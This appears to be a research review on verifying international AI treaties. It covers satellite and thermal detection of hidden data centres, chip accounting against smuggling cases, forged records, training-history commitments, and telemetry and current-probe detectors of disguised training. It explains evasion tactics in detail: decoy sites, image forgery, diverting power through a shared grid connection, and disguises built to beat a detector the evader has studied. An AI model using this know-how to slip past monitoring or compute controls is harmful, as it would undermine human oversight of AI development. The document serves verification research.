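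Researchers have already run large automated searches for other kinds of structures. In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled over 1.3 million image tiles, at about 15 centimetres per pixel, to look for brick kilns in South and Central Asia. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide and dated their construction as far back as October 2017. This shows that AI can track construction globally, although the paper notes that filtering out false positives takes a lot of labour.

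Data centres are probably harder to find than wind turbines, because they vary a great deal between companies and countries, while turbines look much the same everywhere. Models that search for coal and steel plants have performed poorly on plants surrounded by other industry, and a cheater might well build a data centre in such a place.

### Measuring heat

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the computing usually continues day and night. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature changes little throughout the day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres.

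The sharpest commercial thermal images have pixels 3.5 metres wide. SatVu (2025), a British company, released one of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite probably took the picture in 2023, before it failed in orbit that December. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026. The company says a future constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day (DataCentreNews UK), which would make it much easier to check for steady heat. The Rockdale image shows what the sensor can see at a very large, well-known site, but one such image is not enough to estimate the probability of detecting an undeclared data centre.

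Thermal images are especially useful for showing whether a known building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, written by a company that sells such monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt hall in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were installed on the roof, but all were cold. An ordinary photograph could have made the hall look ready to run.

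*Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (Payne Institute, 2025) reports that two weather satellites detected about 2 megawatts of radiated heat some three kilometres north of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, shortly before the plant was bombed in June 2025. This doesn't show that the satellites could find a 2-megawatt data centre, because the source was much hotter, at about 1,200 kelvin. A surface at that temperature radiates more than 200 times as much heat per square metre as a cooling unit at 310 kelvin (37°C). Since 2023, Stanford HAI has supported work on using AI to read sharper thermal images for nuclear monitoring, where the targets are often cooler.

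### Where a cheater could hide a site

Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, but in most open coastal water it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms hum at similar frequencies. Once running, such a site might escape notice completely.

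Building it in secret would be much harder. Few shipyards can make the pressure vessels, and of about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, perhaps 20 to 30 could install the power cable, so inspectors could watch them all. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and some of the most common faults in such clusters need a person to replug or clean a part.

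Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheater to do better on land. Staff can reach an underground site, such as a converted mine, far more easily than one on the seabed. To find the underground site, inspectors would need to notice the excavation or the power supply, or use instruments that sense underground construction. An ordinary industrial building is easier still for the cheater, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. They accept that both land sites would be easier to detect after construction than an underwater one. They ranked the sites' relative difficulty by judgement rather than by field test.

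A cheater could also divide the work among twenty sites of 5,000 H100s, each too small for Clymer's classifier to recognise. If the smaller size cut the chance of finding each site from the earlier example's 10% to 2%, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 88% to 33%. Detection gets harder as chips become more efficient, because more compute fits into a building too small to stand out.

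Satellite images can't show undeclared chips inside a declared data centre, since the building is supposed to look like a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its design to look for hidden rooms, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants.

### Decoys and forged images

A cheater could also build decoys to give inspectors too many sites to check. If a state hid one covert site among nineteen decoys and inspectors could visit seven of the twenty, they would have a 35% chance of reaching the real one. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost about $12 billion per gigawatt, or $120 million for a 10-megawatt site. Nineteen full copies without chips would therefore cost about $2.3 billion, though cheaper shells would be enough if inspectors had only ordinary camera images. A thermal camera would show an empty hall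 as cold, so a convincing decoy would also have to use power. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one decoy at 10 megawatts would cost about $7 million a year. A state prepared to spend billions on evasion could afford all of this, but the extra construction would draw attention.

Researchers have hidden a car from an image detector by placing a printed pattern on its roof. Hiding a large building, its generators and its substation this way would be harder, and a person looking at the image would still see them. The risk is that the first automated filter discards the image before an analyst sees it. Inspectors could reduce that risk by having people check a random sample of the discarded images and by running a second detector with different blind spots.

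A cheater could use an image generator to alter a satellite image before it reached the inspector, for example to remove a building. Software can look for signs of forgery, but software that does well in a laboratory may do less well in a treaty dispute. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that forgery detectors need genuine examples to learn from, and that an adversary can limit how many its opponent collects. This problem is smaller for land that satellites have photographed for years, since inspectors can compare a suspect image with archived ones.

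Protecting image files is safer than relying on spotting fakes. A satellite can attach a digital signature to each image, a code calculated from the image and a secret key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then check whether the image has changed since it was signed. This also makes it harder for an accused state to dismiss a genuine picture as a fake. But the check cannot show whether someone stole the key, the operator was dishonest, or the satellite photographed a decoy.

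Using images from several operators helps with the first two problems. Epoch AI already buys images from suppliers including Vantor and Airbus and also checks free Sentinel-2 images. A forger would have to make matching changes to all of them. Using different types of sensor makes forgery even harder. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night, might still show a building that someone had erased from a photograph.

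### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than it helps sensing. Many strategists have instead predicted that better sensors and more computing would leave armies nowhere to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with writers who fear that a superintelligent AI could enable a disarming strike against a nuclear rival.

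Geist and Blumenthal start from the premise that the hider has better information. A state knows where its own forces are, so it can train a deception system on complete data about them. The other side has to train its detectors on partial, noisy data, some of which may be false. Geist calls such deception systems "fog of war machines". *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's 2023 book, lists AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception among their components. Such a system might confuse the enemy without persuading it of anything in particular.

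*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* adds two reasons why more data may not solve the problem, which Lin (2025) explains in another review of the book. Analysts who suspect that some reports are false need a theory of which ones to ignore, and they can't get it from the reports alone, because any of them might be false. Working out where the forces are also becomes harder as data accumulate. Many arrangements of forces could fit the same readings, and checking which one fits them all can take longer than a commander has. Meanwhile, the hider adapts and can test each countermeasure against a simulated attack on its own forces.

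Lin notes that the argument about calculation applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the system's designers made sound assumptions.

Geist's book is mainly about missile launchers and submarines, which move, so someone planning a strike on them needs to know their current positions. A data centre stays in the same place for years, and inspectors can take months to study it. They can also examine suspicious buildings one at a time, rather than locate hundreds of moving objects at once. This makes the argument about calculation much weaker here. The argument about information holds up better, because a cheater knows where its covert sites are and can buy commercial images of them to see roughly what inspectors see.

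The best reply to Geist is that a large data centre must draw power and shed heat for as long as it runs, and no deception software can reduce the energy its chips need. To hide a 150-megawatt site, a cheater would have to keep up a false explanation for months while optical, thermal and radar satellites observed it, and few kinds of building could plausibly use that much power. A 6-megawatt site is easier to disguise because many factories give off that much heat for lawful reasons. To find out where the heat came from, inspectors would need the building's electricity records or a look inside.

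## Cross-checking declarations against trade and electricity records

Utilities bill data centres for electricity, chip makers keep sales ledgers, customs offices log imports, and company registries list owners. Inspectors can use these records to test whether a declaration is complete and whether it agrees with itself and with what other parties have on file.

### Chip accounting

The basic test of whether a declaration is complete is to compare the number of AI chips a state declares with the number it should have. Inspectors calculate the expected number by taking the chips the state had when the agreement began, adding those it has since made or imported, and subtracting those it has exported, retired or lost. The state has to explain any discrepancy.

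Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent figure "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid, it is almost never zero, because every measurement is slightly off. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its typical overall error is 1%, its records will often be off by 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so enough plutonium for ten bombs could go missing without the discrepancy looking unusual.

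The same thing can happen with chips. The figures below are invented, for a state with about a million of them.

| Entry | Chips | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, production and net imports | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Retired or lost | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Declared | 955,000 | 4,800 |
| Discrepancy | 5,000 | 11,800 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other three. Inspectors who accept a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm only if more than about 19,400 chips seemed to be missing. If a state diverted 5,000 chips, enough for the smallest project the RAND scheme is meant to catch, inspectors would raise an alarm only about 11% of the time. They would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion only if the state diverted about 38,800 chips.

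Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium powder because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Inspectors can match individual chips against the maker's sales list instead of comparing totals. The remaining errors would come from poor record-keeping, such as unlogged resales. If matching cut the typical error to 1,200 chips, a diversion of 5,000 would set off the alarm more than 99% of the time.

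The opening stock is the hardest entry to fill in, because nobody has a central record of the chips already sold. The IAEA faces a similar gap with thirteen states, whose old form of agreement excuses them from an initial report on all their nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about whether such states comply.

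The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would reconstruct the opening stock of chips from several years of sales records from chip makers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server manufacturers. Each state's own authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors would spot-check a sample. If 5,000 of a million chips sold were missing from the declaration, a random sample of 600 chips from the sales records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would have to draw the sample from the manufacturers' own lists, because a cheating state could delete the entries for undeclared chips from its copy.

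A cheater could also overstate its losses. In the example, claiming 45,000 retired chips instead of 40,000 would make the discrepancy disappear. Inspectors could prevent this by counting a chip as retired only if they had watched someone destroy it.

### What records caught in smuggling cases

The closest thing to a real test of chip accounting is the enforcement of American export controls, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China between late April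 and mid-May 2025 alone. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, that would be between 8,000 and 14,000 chips.

The records did arouse suspicion. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Two defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, and one of them allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

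In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left. If so, at eight chips per server, an inspector doing chip accounting would have recorded almost 17,000 missing chips as present. One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

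Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas, which counting boxes and reading labels could not do. Even if only a tenth of the servers had been fakes, testing 30 at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one. Electricity records would also have helped, because 17,000 working chips need about 20 megawatts. A company that left them all in boxes would have had to explain why it bought them.

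In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* that the group allegedly forged documents and staged an audit of a fake data centre. Seventy-four servers reached China, and officials seized the other 56 (43%) at the border. Because the 43% comes from a scheme the authorities discovered, the share they stop across all smuggling must be lower if other schemes go unnoticed.

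Some of the American cases show what a single record can miss. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers looked valid when the goods left because they named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports there needed no licence at the time. Someone would have had to track the servers further to find the problem, which customs records allow in principle. If a country logs 3,000 servers arriving and 1,000 leaving, inspectors can ask to see the other 2,000.

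In other cases, the buyer's identity is the warning sign. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Tampa case involving four people, in which the chips' buyer was a company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors found that it had never completed a property deal. Anyone who had compared its orders with its business records could have questioned why it needed AI chips.

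An inspectorate probably shouldn't leave such questions to the seller, who loses money by asking them. American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks on its customers (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

### Electricity, cooling and ownership

A state that hid chips from the accounts would still need electricity to run them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states may be more willing to share them.

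National electricity totals are no use for finding a 6-megawatt site. Running all year, it would use about 53 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.0005% of the roughly 10 million that China uses. Records of individual grid connections are far more informative, because 6 megawatts is a lot for a building registered as a warehouse. The owner also has to apply for the connection before the site can run, which gives inspectors an early warning.

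A cheater can best hide its electricity use by sharing a grid connection with a much larger user. A 6-megawatt site connected through a 400-megawatt metal smelter would add 1.5% to the smelter's recorded use, less than that use might vary from month to month. Generating power on site avoids the grid but leaves records of fuel purchases.

Orders for chillers, transformers and backup generators provide further clues, though hospitals and refrigerated warehouses buy them too. Each clue is weak alone, but inspectors can combine them. In the earlier example, the odds that a given site is covert start at 1 to 2,499. Suppose an oversized grid connection is ten times as common at covert sites as at lawful ones, heavy cooling equipment five times and a newly founded owner four times. Together, these clues would multiply the odds by 200, to about 1 to 12. But a refrigerated warehouse has both a large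 connection and heavy cooling because it keeps goods cold, so the two clues overlap. Counting those two as one clue with a factor of ten would multiply the odds by only 40, to about 1 to 62.

Ownership records matter most when a cheater splits its purchases. Twenty companies that each buy 250 chips look like unrelated small customers until someone notices that they share a director or an address. Finding such links by hand is slow because the same person may appear under different spellings, in different alphabets and in several countries' registries. AI probably helps inspectors a good deal with this work, provided that states give them access to the registries.

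### How software scores a record

Anomaly detection software learns what ordinary records look like and scores each new one by how far it departs from them. A simple score is the number of standard deviations a value lies from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely ordinary values spread. Suppose food factories of a certain size draw 4 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A factory that draws 6 megawatts scores 2, and if the values follow a bell curve, about 2% of ordinary factories score at least that high.

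A second measurement can make the case much stronger. If these factories average half as much power use at night as by day, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a factory whose night-time use is 95% of its daytime use scores 3. If the two measurements are unrelated, fewer than one ordinary factory in 30,000 would score that high on both. More elaborate systems learn how dozens of entries normally relate and flag records that break the pattern.

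A high score means only that a record is unusual. Investigators with enough confirmed violations to learn from, such as customs agencies, can train software to predict violations directly. *DATE* (Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested such a system on five years of import data, in which 2.24% of the test records were fraudulent. Of the 1% of records with the highest scores, 92.7% were fraudulent. Inspecting only that 1% would therefore find about 41% of all the fraudulent records.

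Violations of an AI agreement would probably be much rarer. With the same error rates and one violation per 100,000 records, the software would raise about 180 false alarms for each violation it caught. The agreement would also start with no confirmed violations, so developers would have to train the software on smuggling cases or simulated ones.

Work on money laundering shows how quickly a trained detector can go out of date. Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, trained software on labelled bitcoin transactions. Their best standard method caught about two-thirds of the illicit ones, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. But when a large black market closed partway through the test period, every method they tried did badly on later transactions. This happened without anyone trying to defeat the software, and a state that was trying would change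 its habits on purpose.

### How the IAEA uses AI

The IAEA has more experience than anyone else in checking states' declarations against other evidence, and its workload explains its interest in AI. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2017 it acquired only 556 images.

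IAEA analysts compare each declaration with what inspectors find and with outside information such as scientific papers, news and trade databases. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that continuously collects documents from the web, which analysts then review and label. The agency has built prototypes that predict how relevant a new document is and sort it by the stage of nuclear fuel production it concerns. If scientists published research on uranium enrichment that their government had not declared, such a tool could rank the paper near the top of the documents for an analyst to review. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes similar work by agency staff.

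The agency's 2025 report describes practical progress. Software now helps to enter declarations that arrive on paper, and staff have a chatbot that runs on the agency's own computers. Image-recognition software for reviewing camera footage has advanced furthest. The agency has authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and reports that it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review. A treaty negotiator can't infer from the time saved how many violations the software would miss.

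The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of the agency's January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend a verdict on a state, partly because language models sometimes give convincing but false answers. An inspectorate that accused a government based on an invented document would struggle to recover its reputation.

An AI inspectorate may find the IAEA's method for deciding where to look as useful as the agency's software. For each state, analysts list the ways it could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and set higher detection targets for the quicker ones. As the agency applied a revised version of this method, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost every state. For AI, buying smuggled chips might take months and building a secret chip factory many years, so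 inspectors would put most of their effort into trade records.

### Forged records

A language model can now write a year of invoices, delivery notes and maintenance logs in an afternoon, with believable prices and occasional typing errors. It can also generate sensor readings with realistic noise. The IAEA workshop summary warns that generative AI enables disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

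Forgery could also produce false accusations. Parada and colleagues note that some IAEA investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with information from outside organisations, and that a state could use AI to forge evidence against another. The agency assesses outside information before relying on it, and an AI inspectorate would need to do the same.

Polished documents are now weak evidence, so inspectors will have to rely more on whether separate parties' records agree. When a company buys a server, the manufacturer, shipping firm, bank, customs office and electricity supplier may all have a related record. Even a perfectly forged invoice won't match the manufacturer's ledger unless someone alters the ledger too.

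A state may control most of these records, unlike a smuggler, who controls few. If each of the five had an independent 30% chance of exposing a false story, together they would expose it 83% of the time. If the cheating government controls the bank, the customs office and the electricity supplier, only two useful records remain, and the chance falls to 51%. Inspectors should therefore give most weight to records held abroad. A state that makes its own chips, servers and cooling equipment leaves few foreign records, so checking trade records will work less well against China as its domestic chip industry grows.

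AI makes false paperwork easier to produce, but it changes the balance between inspectors and cheaters less, because a cheater still needs a break-in or an accomplice to put matching entries into a foreign company's accounts.

### Commitments and claimed training histories

Records of the computing itself are harder to check, because often nobody outside the data centre has a copy. A cryptographic technique called a commitment partly solves this problem. The operator runs a log file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The operator gives the inspector the hash at once and keeps the file secret. If the inspector later asks for the file, the operator has to produce the original, because changing even one letter changes the hash, and no known computer can find a different file with the same hash.

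The operator can repeatedly combine fingerprints in pairs until a single one covers a million logs. It can then reveal one log and prove that it belonged to the set by supplying about 20 other fingerprints, which lets companies with secrets to protect keep the rest of their logs private.

A commitment forces a cheater to settle on a false story before knowing what inspectors will ask or what other evidence they will find, but it can't show that a log was true when the operator wrote it.

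Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a verification scheme based on this idea. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a history of each training run, including saved copies of the model, the data and the settings. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a training history that accounted for every fingerprint. A computer trusted by both sides would re-run parts of that history to check that the claimed data and settings led from one saved copy to the next. Shavit also proposed tracking the chip supply so that nobody could avoid the system by using unregistered chips.

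At a very large site, a hidden run on 5,000 of 100,000 chips could escape compute accounting, but inspectors can check for one efficiently by sampling chip logs. Under Shavit's scheme, reading the logs of 60 random chips would give them a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. This assumes that each chip in the run recorded a fingerprint during it and that the cheater could not tamper with the recording. Scher and Thiergart add that getting a computer both sides trust is itself difficult.

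Re-running part of a training job can also fail to expose a false declaration. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding, so an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep false records within that tolerance, much as someone stealing plutonium can keep the amount taken within the measurement error.

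Training histories have proved easier to forge than researchers first argued. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early way to check them and argued that forging one would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers soon found a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) produced forgeries that took a fraction of the computing earlier ones needed and worked against different versions of the check. It concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training works.

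*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) strengthened the defence. Its method requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which leaves less freedom to invent a history afterwards. It also tests whether each saved copy of the model fits the data it was supposedly just trained on slightly better than other data, as happens in real training. These checks caught every forgery then known from earlier research, but a state would look for new ones. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem.

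If a cheater could fake the history of a 10.8 million chip-hour job using a tenth of the computing, it would have 9.7 million chip-hours left for forbidden work. The electricity bill might look normal, because the forbidden run would use the power that the declared job was supposed to need. To notice the switch, inspectors would have to work out which job the chips were running from how the chips behaved.

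## Recognising disguised training from chip measurements

Training leaves a physical trace because it includes steps that inference does not. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference consists of a forward pass, in which a chip runs each token through the model to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the model's error, and a weight update, which changes the weights to reduce that error. For a model with 10 billion weights, the forward pass takes about 20 billion FLOP per token and the backward pass about 40 billion. Training therefore takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference.

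An inspector can't detect training just by looking for chips that do three times as many calculations a second, because a chip running inference at full capacity may do as many as one that is training, while processing three times as many tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 deliberately awkward ways of running models without training them. In 101 of these, the chip's balance between calculation and memory traffic was typical of training.

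Inspectors can learn more from the order of events. The chip calculates intensively during the forward and backward passes, then mostly moves numbers in and out of memory during the weight update, so its power draw dips briefly at every update. Chips that train one model together also have to exchange results at each step, which shows in the traffic between them. A cheater can rearrange these events or hide them among other work, but can't train a model without updating its weights.

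### Telemetry from nine chip models

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry alone is enough to recognise training. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings contain no model weights or training data, so an operator has less reason to refuse to share them.

The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop part to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 were work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. For each half-minute of telemetry, it received 166 statistics, such as how regularly the power rose and fell.

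On runs it had not learned from, the detector was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. These figures include disguised runs, but the detector had learned from other runs with the same disguises. After learning from any eight of the nine chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth.

Rahman and Tajdari tested how the detector would cope with an opponent by playing both sides for five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained it on those disguises to produce a hardened detector. They ended up with 20 families of evasion. The table gives the share of disguised training that each kind of detector caught. For the last column, they left one family at a time out of the retraining and tested the detector on that family.

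| Kind of disguise | Detector trained only on ordinary work | Hardened detector, new disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears (round 1) | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work (round 2) | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference (round 3) | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one chip (round 4) | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips (round 4) | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
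| Exploiting knowledge of the detector (round 5) | Not tested | 43–87% |

The unprepared detector caught one disguise 6% of the time and missed another every time. The hardened detector caught a disguise every time once it had examples of that disguise. Against new disguises, it caught 95.2% on average across the 18 families that did not rely on inside knowledge. A cheater would choose a disguise deliberately, though, and the detector caught the most successful of those 18 families 59% of the time.

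In the fifth round, the evader had a copy of the previous detector and could study how it worked. The resulting disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining the detector again raised its detection of those disguises to 100%, but when Rahman and Tajdari left one of the two families of disguises out of the retraining, the detector caught 43% of the omitted disguises in one case and 87% in the other. They call the evader's access to the detector a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the inspectorate. Under a treaty, such access could be normal, since states may insist on examining the detector.

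A covert training run lasts for months, which allows repeated checks, but these may not make up for a detection rate as low as 43%. A cheater would repeat the same disguise, and a disguise that evades the detector once will probably evade it again.

The multi-chip result matters more for an agreement on large-scale AI, since the RAND scheme covers only projects with thousands of chips. Hardened detectors caught at least 99.6% of each multi-chip family, even when the disguise was new, because traffic between chips provided more evidence. However, Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a single machine. All four multi-chip families also come from the fourth round, before the evader had a copy of the detector, so the 99.6% may not hold against an evader that has one.

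### False alarms across a large data centre

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% per half-minute is far too high for inspectors to follow up every alarm. A day contains 2,880 half-minutes, so a chip used lawfully would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day, with around 3,060 chips flagged at any moment.

Whether that number is manageable depends on what causes the errors. If they are random, inspectors could ignore individual alarms and watch the total number of flagged chips, which would rarely change by more than about 150. A hidden run on 5,000 of the chips would raise the total from 3,060 to about 7,850, or to about 5,060 if the run used a disguise that the detector catches only 43% of the time.

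If the false alarms come from particular lawful jobs that resemble training, their number will rise and fall with customers' demand for those jobs, and a busy week could look the same as a hidden training run. At least some false alarms probably do come from such jobs, since reading a long prompt, for example, keeps a chip calculating much as training does. Inspectors would then need more information from operators about which customers' jobs tend to cause false alarms.

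They could also raise the detector's threshold, so that it flags a chip only when the estimated probability of training is higher. This would produce fewer false alarms but miss more violations. The 3.06% is only a rough guide, because it depends on the mix of lawful work in the experiment. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many users at once, which is a large part of what commercial data centres do.

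### What makes telemetry trustworthy

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software in a data centre could send inspectors invented numbers, or replay telemetry from an earlier lawful job while the chips train a forbidden model. A better detector would not help, because the data it received would not show what the chips were doing.

Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards. The chip must protect the path from its sensors to the monitoring program, so that the operator's software cannot change the readings. It must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and tie them to a fresh number from the inspector, so that the operator cannot pass off old readings as new. The machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program, because the operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

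An obvious place for the monitoring program is a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine's software can't read or alter. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves and demonstrated cheap attacks on Nvidia's equivalent. A state would have far more money for such attacks than an academic laboratory. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work.

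### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor that the inspector owns avoids much of this problem. For example, a power meter can detect work that the AI chip's telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a cheap meter and found that, for ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported for itself. With several of the disguises, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy.

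In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a more sensitive instrument, clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cable, so it doesn't rely on the operator's software. Each five-second recording contained about 50 million measurements.

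The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. These covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not learned from. It recognised training mainly by the weight update. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with about 38,000 measurements a second instead of 10 million. Inspectors may therefore be able to use slower instruments, which could reduce the cost if an agreement required thousands of probes.

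Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. As in the telemetry experiment, they tested the detector on each kind in turn after hardening it on the other three. It caught three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time. The other kind hid small, occasional weight updates in a long stream of inference, and the detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. The telemetry detector also had its worst result, 43%, against a very similar disguise.

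The detector performed poorly because it calculated its statistics over the full five-second recording, and the update took up only about 1% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current during an update, and detection rose to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold high enough that it would not flag any lawful recording in their collection, so it could not add false alarms there. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on others, it did add false alarms. They also wrote the rule after studying the disguise, so the 98% measures how well inspectors can respond to a known trick. An evader who knew about the rule would look for a way around it.

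Disguise slowed training substantially. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the evader lost between 28% and 69% of its training throughput, the number of tokens it could train on per second. At those rates, the earlier example of a hidden run of 10.8 million chip-hours would need between 15 and 35 million, which would take 5,000 chips between four and ten months instead of three. A patient state could accept the delay, but inspectors would have more time to find the project by other means.

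The hardest disguise to detect also limits what the model can learn, because it changes only a small fraction of the model's weights. A cheater could use it to adapt an existing model, but it would be much less useful for building a more capable one from scratch.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, so they could not show that a detector developed on one machine would work on another. Inspectors would also need physical access to fit the probes, and probably people on site to make sure nobody tampered with them.

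### Detectors that learn only permitted work

Both of these detectors learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The inspector records a site's permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so the detector needs no examples of training or of disguises.

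Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The permitted work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Anomaly detection software learned the current patterns of this work and scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of their windows fell below. The two sets of recordings form the reference.

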